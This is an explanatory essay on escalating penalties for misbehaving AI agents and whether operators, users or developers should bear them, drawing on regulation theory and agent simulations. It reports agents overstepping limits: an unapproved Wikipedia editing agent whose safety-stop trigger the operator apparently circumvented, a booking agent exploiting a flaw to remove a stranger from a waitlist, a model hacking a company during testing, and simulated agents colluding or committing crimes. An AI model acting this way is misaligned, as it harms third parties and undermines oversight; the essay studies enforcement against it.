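# Escalating penalties for misbehaving AI agents, and who should bear them

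## AI agents, the platforms they act on and the parties behind them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions by itself, such as buying, posting or changing files, to carry out a task. Agents often act on platforms, such as shops, social networks and code hosts, that other parties own and set rules for. Platforms have long responded to rule-breaking by human account holders with warnings, suspensions and bans, and they now use the same measures on agents. These measures fit agents awkwardly because a person who breaks a rule also feels the penalty, while an agent has at least one person or company behind it, and often several, some of whom may not have known what it did. An enforcement ladder (a published series of increasingly severe measures, with rules for moving up and down) therefore has to specify both how severe the penalty is and who bears it.

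In the first week of March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia's coverage of AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new articles. According to *TomWikiAssist*, a detailed report in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia, volunteer patrollers recognised the prose as machine-written and flagged it on March 6. The account replied that it was an AI agent running on Claude, Anthropic's model, and OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act on its own. Wikipedia requires approval for bots and this one had none, so an editor blocked it indefinitely. Nobody seems to have thought the edits were malicious, and the newsletter rated one of the new articles a competent summary.

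Wikipedia blocked the agent's account, which leaves open whether it should have acted against someone else. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial firm, had set the agent to add important material he thought Wikipedia lacked. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that he told it to edit, but the agent wrote on its blog that it chose the articles and made the changes without human approval. OpenClaw gave the underlying model the means to act, and Anthropic had trained that model.

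Editors tried one measure aimed at the model, a string of characters meant to trigger a safety stop in any system that runs on Claude. Gizmodo reports that it failed. The Wikipedian reports that it worked once but failed several days later, and that an editor found evidence in the public code history that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. The Wikipedian's account is probably the better one because it explains the failure. If it is right, the operator undid a measure that had briefly worked on the agent.

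### Who stands behind an agent

The operator is the person or organisation that deploys and configures the agent, which acts under the operator's account. The user is whoever gives the agent a task. The operator and user are often the same person, as with Jacobs, but when a customer asks the booking agent on a travel company's website for a cheap flight, the company is the operator and the customer is the user. The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent product that others operate. One party can train the model and another build the product, as Anthropic and the makers of OpenClaw did in the Wikipedia case.

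The developer supplies the model or product, the operator sets it up, the user asks for something, and the agent acts on the platform. Other firms can sit between these parties. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* includes a cloud provider among those who might share responsibility for harm, along with the model maker, the company that customised the agent and the user.

A case from Australia in August 2026 shows that an agent may harm someone without its user intending it. A man whom the press called Andrew asked his OpenClaw assistant to book his gym classes, and it got around the booking limits to reserve places months ahead. He then asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. It exploited a flaw in the booking software that let one customer cancel another's place, and removed a stranger from the queue. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security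 agency, described the removal as something the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse. Andrew was both user and operator here, and the gym's booking system was the platform. The story rests largely on his own account, and ACS's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes public scepticism about it because he works for a company that sells AI products. The account is technically plausible, though, and the division of roles would be the same even if he had exaggerated the details.

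Sometimes one company has two roles. ACS also reports that Meta disclosed in the same month that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, after a misconfiguration gave the model internet access. Meta had trained the model and was running it, so it was both developer and operator. In a November 2026 dispute, Meta was both developer and platform. *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) describes how Joe Thomas, who owns a South Carolina countertop business, gave Meta's Muse agent access to his Facebook pages. Meta's moderation system misidentified the agent as a hacker and disabled the accounts. A platform that also developed the agent has an interest in who is blamed, and unlike other platforms, it can correct the agent as well as the account.

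The opposite extreme is a person who runs an open-weight model at home. The developer of such a model has published its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run it. The person at home is both operator and user, and perhaps also the builder of the agent product. The company that trained the model cannot switch off a downloaded copy and will usually not know it exists.

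Earlier rules for bots did not need all these distinctions. *Not all who are bots are evil* (Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues, 2022) examined the official documents of nine platforms, including Facebook, Twitter, Telegram and Wikipedia, as they stood in 2020 and 2021. Every platform except Telegram and Viber held a bot's "developer" accountable for what it did. "Developer" mostly meant the person who had written the script and was running it, which is closer to an operator in the present sense. This rule was workable while a bot's author also decided, line by line, what the bot would do. With an agent, one company shapes the general behaviour, another party supplies the tools and permissions, and a third gives an instruction that may be one sentence long. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of how such systems go wrong, observes that people tend to hold the owner responsible by default, although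 the agents do not reliably behave as if they answered to that owner.

### How an agent differs from a human account holder

An agent may not remember being sanctioned, whereas a person who returns from a week's suspension knows that it happened and usually knows why. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, sets out rules for knowledge bases that agents write and review together. He notes that many agents keep no memory between interactions, and concludes that sanctions on agents must work as access controls enforced by the system and cannot rely on the agent learning a lesson. His simulation never exercised the sanctions he designed, so their effect is unknown, but his point about memory does not depend on the simulation. Whether an agent remembers a sanction depends on how its operator has set it up. TomWikiAssist, for example, answered editors' questions about its purpose days after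 it was blocked and published a blog post about the affair, so it had some record to draw on.

Agents can also multiply. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection and brings in several other companies' agents to help. Three months later, investigators arrive because one of the agents has used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one did it or even how many there were. Platforms face a simpler version of this problem when an operator whose agent has been banned starts another copy under a new account. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares this to the "phoenix company", a firm that closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name. People can open second accounts too, but a person has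 one face, one reputation and a limited number of hours. Johnson lists the minimal social consequences of a banned identity among the ways agents differ from human contributors.

An account also doesn't guarantee that the same agent is still behind it, because an operator can change the model, instructions or tools overnight without changing the account name. *AI Identity* (2026), which compares human and machine identity, finds no stable behaviour that could identify an agent as a fingerprint identifies a person, because identical inputs can produce different outputs and a configuration change can alter behaviour between registration and action.

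Agents can also act much faster than people. An agent that posts once a second makes 3,600 posts in an hour. In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed Wikipedia's stricter rule on AI-generated text, says that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than any human editor. A moderator who takes two days to respond may be quick enough to deal with a rude commenter but too slow to contain such an agent. Speed is not a reliable sign of an agent, though, since TomWikiAssist edited at a human pace and rules written for high-volume bots did not catch it.

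Finally, thousands of agents may share one model. Johnson notes that this is a problem for voting, because ten reviewers built on the same model do not give ten independent opinions. Their faults should be correlated too. If a model tends to get round booking limits, agents belonging to unrelated operators may all start doing it, and a platform that treats each as a separate offender will miss the common cause. A platform could also make the opposite mistake and shut out every agent built on that model because one badly configured agent misbehaved.

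### What a penalty is for

Penalties have several aims. A penalty on a person usually serves them together, but a penalty on software can serve some without the others. Deterrence prevents violations by making someone expect to lose from them. Containment prevents harm by removing the agent's ability to act, whether or not anyone is deterred. Repair undoes the damage or compensates for it. A penalty can also express blame, making it clear to the offender and onlookers that the conduct was wrong.

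Deterrence works only on a party that can foresee a loss and change course to avoid it. Operators and developers can, since they have accounts, customers and money at stake. Users can too, but a platform often has no dealings with them and may not know who they are. Whether the agent itself can is disputed. Arbel and colleagues argue that a competent agent pursuing a goal will refrain from harmful conduct if the sanction would, on balance, set the goal back, and that this requires nothing like consciousness. Their argument holds only if the sanction lands on the agent that did the harm, which is a demanding condition. It also assumes that the agent knows of the sanction and takes it into account, and only experiments can show how often real agents do.

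Containment requires much less, because revoking a password or access key stops an agent even if it was never given the rule, has kept no record of the last warning or has been instructed to ignore both. It is therefore the only aim a platform can pursue against the agent directly with some confidence. But revocation stops only one account. To stop the agent's copies as well, the platform has to reach the operator, who can switch off all the agents they run. The developer can go further by cutting off a customer or correcting the model for everyone, unless it is an open-weight model running on someone's own machine.

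An agent can do little to repair the harm it causes. When Andrew asked his assistant to put the stranger back on the waitlist, it replied that it could not, though it did later write and send the software provider a warning about the flaw at his request. An agent also cannot pay compensation, because it has no legal personality and owns nothing. The money has to come from the operator, the user or the developer, or from funds that one of them has set aside beforehand. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that agents might have to carry registered capital or insurance against the damage they cause. In a case like the gym's, the platform is probably best placed to restore the lost booking.

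Blame is the hardest of these to apply to software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that agents record their disapproval when another agent breaks a rule, but concedes that nobody knows whether such signals change what the receiving agent does next. TomWikiAssist's blog post called the block "Fair", but this is weak evidence that the agent accepted blame, because a model can produce a suitable sentence without doing so. Jacobs also said that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the episode. He called the ban an overreaction, but he at least understood that Wikipedia's editors were censuring something, and he could argue back.

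*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* ranks reform above the other purposes of a sanction. A penalty may itself reform a human offender, but reforming an agent requires somebody to edit its instructions, remove a tool or retrain the model. A platform can only give the operator or developer a reason to make these changes, unless it fills one of those roles itself.

### When a penalty goes too far

A measure can serve a good aim and still be excessive. The usual test, which lawyers call proportionality, requires that the measure can achieve its aim, that no milder measure would achieve it as well, and that its harms do not outweigh its benefits. Suppose an agent posts one spam advertisement on a social network, and the platform bans it for life.

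The lifetime ban contains the agent on that account, but an operator who can open a new account in a few minutes can quickly get around it. The ban can also remain after the reason for it is gone. If the operator replaces the model and rewrites the instructions next month, the ban will apply to an agent that never posted any spam.

The ban more clearly fails the test of whether milder measures would be enough. The platform could delete the post, limit the agent to a few posts a day, or suspend posting until the operator explains what went wrong and fixes it. Any of these would probably prevent a second advertisement if the operator had made an honest mistake. Regulators who practise responsive regulation start with mild measures partly for this reason. Agents can post so quickly that one spam post may be the first of thousands. A platform can therefore justify suspending an agent immediately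 where it would only have warned a person, but the risk of rapid spam doesn't justify making the suspension permanent.

Of the nine platforms that Makhortykh and colleagues examined, five had a uniform response to bots that broke the rules, either deactivating the account or limiting what it could do. Only Facebook, Twitter and Slack had graduated responses. These were written policies, and the platforms may have been more flexible in practice. But a platform with a single penalty will tend to punish minor offences too harshly or serious ones too lightly.

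The ban prevents only a few more advertisements, which a filter might have caught anyway, but it can do considerable harm. Thomas lost access to his Facebook pages for about a week, and new enquiries stopped because he does all his marketing through Facebook advertisements. Koebler reports that his lawsuit claims $25,000 or more in lost work, a figure no court has tested. He recovered the accounts only after a senator's office took up the matter. Even if the loss was a fraction of that sum, a permanent ban would be a harsh penalty for one unwanted post.

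The severity of a lifetime ban depends almost entirely on which party it binds, so a platform cannot judge the penalty until it has decided whom to ban. If the ban binds only the agent's account, and the operator can replace the account for free, it does little harm and deters hardly anyone. If it extends to the operator and every agent in the fleet, it may put the operator out of business. If it extends to every agent that runs on the same model, it would shut out thousands of operators who had no part in the advertisement.

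## Why enforcement starts low and escalates

Government regulators faced the problem of excessive bans long before platforms did. An agency whose only penalty is to take a television station off the air will rarely dare to use it, and a station that knows this can ignore complaints about minor violations. In *Responsive Regulation*, which supplied the main theory behind enforcement ladders, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that such an agency needs a range of penalties and should normally start with the mildest. Regulators in many countries have since tried this approach. *Organisational capacity for responsive regulation*, by Shover, Job and Carroll, describes how the Australian Taxation Office first used it on small building firms.

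### The enforcement pyramid

When Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, wrote their book, most scholars of regulation believed that companies obey the law only under threat of punishment, while most regulators preferred persuasion. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, including coal mining and nursing homes, and his fieldwork suggested that both groups were partly right. Some nursing-home managers made costly improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Others did as little as they could, and the same company might seem conscientious one month and unscrupulous the next. People who care only about money will exploit a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that starts with punishment offends people who were trying to comply and wastes resources, since a mining inspectorate that works this way will,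 Ayres and Braithwaite remark, spend more time in court than in mines.

Their solution comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In the strategy called tit-for-tat, a player cooperates until the other player cheats, then retaliates, and cooperates again as soon as the other does. The political scientist John Scholz had applied this strategy to regulation. A firm can save money by evading a rule while the regulator is lenient, but both sides do worse in a long fight than if the firm complied and the regulator stayed flexible. If they expect to meet many times, tit-for-tat can make compliance more profitable than evasion.

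The enforcement pyramid replaces the single act of retaliation with a series of steps. In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, the regulator starts with persuasion and a warning letter, then escalates to civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally revocation. Persuasion forms the wide base because the regulator uses it most often. The regulator moves up the pyramid if a firm keeps resisting and back down once it begins to comply.

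Intermediate steps make threats believable. If the law prescribes death for rape, juries that think this excessive will not convict. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, calls a ladder with a large gap above the warning a "broken pyramid". He contrasts it with Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007, which puts compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payments between a warning and prosecution. The steps also make stalling less profitable. A firm facing one fixed penalty can often save money by negotiating for months before complying, but not if the penalty grows while it waits.

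Returning to leniency gives a calculating firm a reason to reform. It also avoids permanently treating a well-meaning firm as a cheat, which Ayres and Braithwaite think would weaken the firm's commitment to the rules.

Ayres and Braithwaite also claim that the severe penalty at the top makes persuasion at the bottom work, and that the harsher this penalty is, the less often the regulator will need to go beyond persuasion. Their evidence was suggestive at best. A survey of 96 Australian agencies found a group that had enormous powers, such as closing a broadcaster or taking over a bank, but hardly ever used them. The survey could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than others. A study of British water-pollution inspectors found that they got results with trivial fines by making prosecution sound terrible. Firms' beliefs about the top penalty may therefore matter more than the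 penalty itself, at least until a firm goes to court and learns what the penalty really is.

A severe threat can also backfire. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* rejects, as a general theory, the claim that a severe maximum penalty encourages cooperation. It cites research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues on resistance to governments, which found that peaceful campaigns succeeded twice as often as armed ones and that adding a violent wing made a peaceful campaign less effective. Closing an account is very different from armed struggle, so this research probably has little bearing on platform bans, but it is a reason not to assume that a harsher threat always brings more cooperation.

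Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) cautions that not every escalating system is responsive regulation. A platform that counts violations and bans the account at the third is escalating, but it ignores whether the operator apologised, fixed the fault or did nothing. In Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, that response should largely determine the next step.

### Graduated sanctions in shared fisheries and forests

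The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found a similar pattern in communities that made their own rules for sharing a resource, such as Spanish farmers who use the same irrigation canals and Japanese villagers who cut wood in the same forest. Some of these arrangements had lasted for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she reported that initial penalties in the durable arrangements were surprisingly low, and that repeat offenders could expect heavier ones, up to banishment.

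Low first penalties puzzled Ostrom, who had spent fifteen years studying the police. In her later *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, she explains that the first penalty was often too small to affect whether breaking the rule was worthwhile. She concluded that it worked mainly as information. An offender learns that somebody noticed, and infers that the community would catch other people too. This matters because most members will follow a rule only while they believe that most others do. The offender also learns from a token penalty that the others still trust him, whereas a large fine may only make someone in unusual difficulty resentful.

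In these communities, the people who imposed penalties usually knew the offender and his circumstances, an advantage that platforms lack. The evidence for graduated sanctions is also weaker than the evidence for Ostrom's work as a whole. She reports that a colleague reviewed 33 studies of her eight principles for durable commons, which include graduated sanctions, and judged 24 of the studies moderately or highly supportive. But *Taking sanctioning seriously*, a historical study of European commons, found that graduated sanctions seemed less important than she had suggested, and that commoners mostly reserved them for immediate threats to the resource.

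### The arithmetic of a ladder

Ostrom was puzzled because economists usually judge a penalty by multiplying it by the chance of incurring it:

expected penalty = probability of detection × penalty

Gary Becker made the economic model of deterrence influential in 1968. It predicts that someone who cares only about money will break a rule whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty, so a warning that costs nothing should deter nobody.

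Suppose an operator gains 100 each time its agent breaks a platform's rule, and the platform detects each violation with probability 0.3. The first time the platform catches the agent, it issues a warning that costs the operator nothing. The second time it imposes a fine of 200, and the third time it withdraws access worth 5,000.

Before the warning, a violation earns 100 and risks no penalty, so an operator that cares only about profit continues until the platform catches it. After the warning, the expected fine is only 0.3 × 200 = 60, so the operator still expects to make 40 on each violation and continues. After the fine, the expected penalty for another violation is 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,500, and the operator stops. On average, the platform catches one in every 1/0.3, or about 3.3, violations, so the operator commits about 2/0.3, or 6.7, before it complies. On average it earns 667, pays one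 fine of 200 and keeps 467.

The platform could change any of the three numbers it controls:

| Ladder | Detection | Fine | Value of access | Expected fine | Average violations before compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 200 | 5,000 | 60 | 6.7 |
| Ten times the loss at the top | 0.3 | 200 | 50,000 | 60 | 6.7 |
| Slightly better detection | 0.4 | 200 | 5,000 | 80 | 5.0 |
| Double the fine | 0.3 | 400 | 5,000 | 120 | 3.3 |
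| Double the detection | 0.6 | 200 | 5,000 | 120 | 1.7 |

Doubling either the fine or the chance of detection raises the expected fine to 120, which is enough to make the operator comply after the warning. But better detection also brings the warning sooner, which halves the number of violations again.

Criminologists have also found fairly consistently that the certainty of punishment, which depends on detection, deters people more than its severity does, although the formula gives the two equal weight. One plausible reason is that people know roughly whether offenders around them get away with it, but have only a vague idea of the penalties. Governments often act on the opposite assumption. *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) reports that several countries drastically raised their penalties for cartels in the belief that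 firms calculate costs and gains.

In the example, raising the loss at the top achieves nothing, because an operator that can comply perfectly will never incur it. Ayres and Braithwaite's claim about the top becomes more plausible if operators make mistakes. Suppose the operator knows that, however careful it is, its agent will break the rule once more by accident. If the operator has already used up the warning and the fine, that accident carries an expected loss of 1,500. Deliberately breaking the rule after the warning would gain it only about 133 (3.3 violations worth 333, minus the fine of 200), so it has good reason to stop once warned. Agents are unpredictable enough that many operators, honest and dishonest, are probably in this position.

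The calculation so far leaves out enforcement delays. If an agent breaks the rule once a second, and the warning and the fine each arrive an hour after the platform catches it, the agent commits about 7,200 violations before the operator complies, rather than 6.7.

Even the highest penalty may then stop deterring the operator. If the platform takes an hour to withdraw access, each violation needs to earn only about 1.40 for the operator to come out ahead despite a loss of 5,000. A lenient first penalty therefore does little harm only if the platform can respond within seconds, or can limit how much the agent does while somebody reviews the case.

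### Tests on real regulators

Firms rarely calculate as neatly as the operator in the example, and researchers have found the theory hard to test on them. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked businesses how an enforcement agency had reacted to them during an investigation and how they had responded. Nielsen and Parker distinguished tit-for-tat from a more conciliatory approach based on restorative justice, which tries to repair harm and relationships. They found little sign of tit-for-tat. Where it occurred, it had a slight effect on behaviour and none on attitudes, while the conciliatory approach improved attitudes but not behaviour.

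They also studied the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Parker and Nielsen (2011) found that businesses which thought the commission both strong and fair behaved better and had better attitudes, as the theory predicts, but only a minority saw it that way. Both results come from firms' own reports. Firms that comply for other reasons may also see the regulator as fairer, so good conduct may partly cause the perception.

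Jeroen van der Heijden, who studies regulatory practice, searched more than 1,000 articles that cited Ayres and Braithwaite's book and found 30 that directly measured how responsive regulation performs, covering 24 separate cases. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), his summary of the review, reports that responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference or the result depended heavily on how regulators applied it. The successes included higher tax revenue in Florida and greater energy savings by Chinese firms, but half of them came without figures. Many of the studies took place within five years of the change in regulation, which may have been too soon to see its full effect.

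Eight successes against six failures is weak support for such an influential theory, and the count gives large and slight improvements equal weight. The review is more useful on when responsive regulation works. It seems to work better when the regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly, when the regulator explains the approach in advance, and when firms know that it will carry out its threats. People who know little about the rules may feel bullied by escalation. Where the rule of law is weak, firms may take a gentle start as a sign that they can manipulate the regulator, so the regulator may have to start with tougher measures.

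Firms' opinion of the rule may matter too. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) proposes that escalation is more likely to work if the regulator can narrow the gap between the law and the moral views of the people it regulates. The hypothesis fits the case of Bryan Jacobs, TomWikiAssist's operator, because a longer block would probably not have changed his mind.

### Objections to starting low

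Some violations are too serious to start with a warning. If one violation can empty a customer's bank account, a platform that waits for a second before imposing a penalty has given up most of what enforcement could achieve. Ostrom describes a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, when a single farmer who broke a dike to steal water could have ruined others, so all the men patrolled every night to prevent even one breach. Ayres and Braithwaite present starting low as a presumption, and a platform can skip the lower penalties in serious cases if it says beforehand which cases qualify. A rough test is how many violations to expect before a warning arrives. If the chance of detecting each violation is 0.3, a profit-seeking operator commits 3.3 on average, which is tolerable for unwanted advertisements but not for theft.

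Starting low also fails when a regulator meets a firm only once, because the firm has no reason to fear the next rung. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will not work on such a firm if it cares only about profit. But they argue that punishing every such offender would cost too much, and that for minor offences the regulator may still do better by asking, since some firms will fix the problem voluntarily. On a platform, an operator that can open new accounts for free is in effect a new customer each time, so it can keep receiving only warnings unless the platform can link the new account to the old one.

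The most thorough criticism of the pyramid comes from Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, who studied how a British government department enforced its rules on fishing, pesticides and waste. In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2007), they point out that the pyramid deals mainly with what a regulator should do after it finds a violation. In fisheries, inspectors could check only a small fraction of boats, and an official audit found it impossible to determine how many infringements went undetected. Such a regulator does not know the number that the example sets at 0.3. A platform has an advantage over a fisheries inspector because it records everything that happens on its own service, but it still detects only the violations that its filters and users recognise.

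Baldwin and Black also doubt that firms respond mainly to the regulator. Competition or the habits of an industry may influence them far more, and if so, escalating step by step wastes time. It may be more efficient to identify which sort of firm causes a problem and treat that sort firmly from the start. Braithwaite later moved some way towards this view. He still recommended beginning with negotiation, but suggested deterrence for firms that calculate, and revoking the licences of those that are incompetent or irrational.

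Escalation is also harder when several authorities oversee the same firm. Baldwin and Black found that three bodies dealt with illegal waste dumping, and they argue that mixed messages weaken any strategy based on clear signals. The problem is worse for agents, which can work on many platforms at once. An operator that sends the same spam to twenty platforms, each using the ladder in the example, can commit about 133 violations before it complies everywhere, and no platform will see more than a few of them.

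Returning to milder penalties can be harder than escalating. Baldwin and Black note that a harsh penalty can damage the relationship on which persuasion depends, and that constant awareness of the threat of harsher penalties may make compliance at the lowest level less than voluntary. Ayres and Braithwaite partly anticipated this, recommending that regulators keep the threat in the background and not insult people with it when they are already cooperating. That advice is difficult to follow on a platform that sends automatic notices threatening a permanent ban.

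Lawyers have objected that the pyramid makes punishment depend on attitude. A firm that causes widespread harm but cooperates may face a much lighter penalty than an obstinate firm that causes little harm. Scott replies that regulators can make this treatment predictable by publishing their enforcement policies and practices. Publishing them does not make the penalties proportionate. It would be better to let the seriousness of the violation set the range of possible penalties, and let cooperation decide where in that range the penalty falls.

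Kolieb, in *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward*, instead criticises the pyramid as too narrow. He proposes a "regulatory diamond", which enforces minimum standards and also encourages firms that aim higher. A platform might, for example, allow more requests per minute to operators with a long clean record. Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, is wary of rewards because he thinks firms are more likely to treat them as a game when they come from a regulator than when they come from a market. But he has since added a "pyramid of supports" to his own model, shown beside the pyramid of sanctions on his website, so the two disagree less than it seems. Giving an agent extra access, though, also means that more can go wrong before anyone intervenes.

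### Where the theory fits operators and developers but not agents

Operators that run a business on a platform fit the theory well. They deal with the platform repeatedly, lose money if it suspends them, and can read a warning and fix the fault. Scott repeats an older classification of firms into those committed to obeying the law, those that obey when it is profitable, and those that lack the competence to obey. Operators probably fall into similar groups. A warning will usually be enough for a travel company whose booking agent has a bug, while deterring a spammer takes a believable threat. A hobbyist who cannot work out why his agent keeps evading booking limits may mean well, but the platform will still have to restrict the agent until somebody fixes it.

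Developers also have a lasting interest in being welcome on platforms, and bad publicity can damage their reputation. But a developer may have no account on the platform, in which case a warning sent to the operator will not reach it. A developer usually gains nothing directly from a single violation, so it weighs the expected penalty against the cost of correcting the model. If the correction is expensive, a small penalty may achieve nothing. If the developer has published an open-weight model and has no further dealings with the people who run it, the theory may not apply, because it depends on a continuing relationship.

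Several assumptions behind escalating penalties fail for the agent itself, since it may not remember a warning, has nothing of its own to lose and can keep running as a copy. Experiments would have to show whether it responds to a threat placed in its instructions. Ostrom's idea of a penalty as information applies better to agents. If a platform rejects a booking and returns a message stating the limit, the agent may well obey for the rest of the task, because the message works like any other instruction. The effect lasts only as long as the agent has access to the message.

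Sometimes neither the agent nor its operator responds to penalties, perhaps because the operator has forgotten that the agent is running. In the example, such an agent would continue through the warning and the fine until the platform withdrew its access at the third catch, after an average of 10 violations (3/0.3). Withdrawing access at the first catch would have reduced that average to 3.3. The warning and the fine would therefore have added 6.7 violations without influencing anyone. Before relying on a warning, a platform should make sure that it has reached a person who can change what the agent does.

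## Whether penalties change what an agent does

Researchers have tested whether agents respond to penalties, mostly in simulated towns, markets and games. The two most detailed experiments, both from 2026, reached almost opposite results. Punishment did nothing to stop the worst offender in a simulated town, but fines nearly eliminated the most serious violations in a simulated market.

### Refusing and punishing crimes in a simulated town

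Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of ten agents, all running on the same version of xAI's Grok. They based it on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which nobody enforced the rules and all ten Grok agents died within four days. Each agent had a written profile, took one turn per simulated hour, and had 39 tools for actions such as moving, talking, working and voting. Four of the tools let agents commit crimes: punching or intimidating another agent, stealing credits and setting fire to a building.

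The researchers compared two kinds of enforcement. In the first, which they call prevention, software refused every attempt to use a crime tool. This is a form of containment. In the second, the crime took effect, but a victim or witness could report it, and the offender was penalized as soon as the report was proven. Without a shared record, a genuine report succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales take legal action over the same crime, which ranged from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. With a shared record, every action left a digitally signed entry that could prove any genuine report.

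In the first two studies, eight runs banned all four tools. Agents in those runs attempted 124 crimes, and refusal stopped all of them. Signing and recording actions without refusing or punishing any of them made no clear difference.

Punishment did much worse. Study 2 compared the approaches over five runs each, and one agent, named Anchor, committed most of the crimes:

| Enforcement | Anchor's crimes | Other agents' crimes | Total |
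|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 39 | 191 |
| Penalties, witness proof | 249 | 18 | 267 |
| Penalties, signed record | 251 | 9 | 260 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. With penalties in force, the other nine agents committed less than half as many crimes as before, while Anchor committed more. Anchor's increase may be due to chance, because the number of crimes varied widely between runs with identical rules. With the signed record, one run had 2 crimes and another had 123.

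Study 2 was a weak test of punishment because agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and they reported only about one in ten. Study 3 let them report from anywhere, which raised the share of crimes reported to about a third. The signed record proved 36 of 39 reports (92%), while witnesses proved 21 of 50 (42%). Agents also committed fewer crimes with the record (118) than with witnesses (154).

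The penalties still had no visible effect on Anchor, the agent that received 54 of the 57 penalties the town imposed in Study 3. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, so the agent typically offended again on its next turn. Another crime followed 49 of the 57 penalties, and seven of the eight exceptions came so near the end of a run that the agent had little time left to offend.

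Offenders also retaliated, committing 32 crimes in Study 3 against agents that had reported them. A platform that relies on reports may therefore expose the people or agents who make them to retaliation, whereas refusal doesn't require anyone to report.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculated that agents still gained more from crime than they could expect to lose. An intimidation added 80 points to an agent's Influence, a score that determined its wages, and a proven report removed 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points with the signed record, which made proof certain (0.33 × 210), and about 34 with witnesses (0.33 × 0.486 × 210). By the same arithmetic, intimidation would have brought no net gain if victims and witnesses had reported 38% of cases with the signed record, or 78% with witness proof.

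The signed record therefore came fairly close to making intimidation unprofitable, but profit was probably not the motive. When the researchers switched off the effects of Influence, crime was lower in three pairs of runs and higher in the other three. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, not as a penalty. A larger penalty of the same kind might not have changed its behaviour either.

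The other agents may have responded, since they committed 28 crimes in Study 3 with witness proof and 11 with the signed record. But the prompts in the signed-record runs also included a statement that a reported crime was always proven, and that statement may have mattered more than the proof itself.

These results call for caution because every agent used the same Grok model, the runs lasted two or three simulated days, and the evidence that punishment fails comes almost entirely from one agent instructed to seek conflict. The researchers also have an interest in the outcome, since two designed the record-keeping protocol and all three designed the system that checks actions against rules. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which makes selective reporting less likely. The finding that refusal stops crime depends little on their good faith, because an action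 that the software refuses cannot take effect.

The studies did not measure how much refusal harms honest agents. Refusal can lead agents to switch to a different crime. In one run of Study 1, the software allowed a limited number of each crime, and the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and turned to punching.

Study 4 tested a dishonest enforcer. The researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them, whose agents included Anchor, run the platform. While this host was honest, no agent committed a crime. The researchers then programmed the host to let its own agents' crimes through, delete the evidence and falsely accuse the other organisations' agents. Anchor committed 71 crimes, and the host upheld none of the 42 complaints about them. It upheld all 55 of its own false accusations, penalising an innocent agent each time.

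The same cheating failed when every organisation checked actions and reports for itself. This follows from the design, because the dishonest organisation had no say over its own agents' actions. The researchers expected the victims to stop complaining or to strike back. Instead, agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and no agent proposed removing any of the host's agents. If real agents behave similarly, a platform that enforces its rules unfairly will learn of it only from operators, if at all.

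### Fines in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put two agents in charge of competing firms that sold the same two products, and instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. In each round, both firms chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Two such firms can earn more by dividing the market, so that each makes mostly one product and faces little competition. Lin and colleagues (2024) had already found that AI agents do this without anyone suggesting it.

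The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rule against collusion. The second added to every prompt a written prohibition that named market division and warned that decisions might be monitored. The third had published rules and escalating penalties for breaking them. A simple program that used no AI model checked the firms' output for signs of collusion and could respond with a warning, then fines, then a suspension that forced a firm's output to zero for several rounds.

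Fines reduced the payoff the agents were trying to maximise. They started at 35% of the round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A firm that stopped dividing the market for two rounds could earn a credit that lowered the fine. In every round, each agent's prompt contained a notice with its current status, any penalties it had paid and how it could recover.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with a prohibition and 5.6% with enforcement. The prohibition's effect was small and unreliable, and collusion between two firms running GPT-5 Mini got worse under it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

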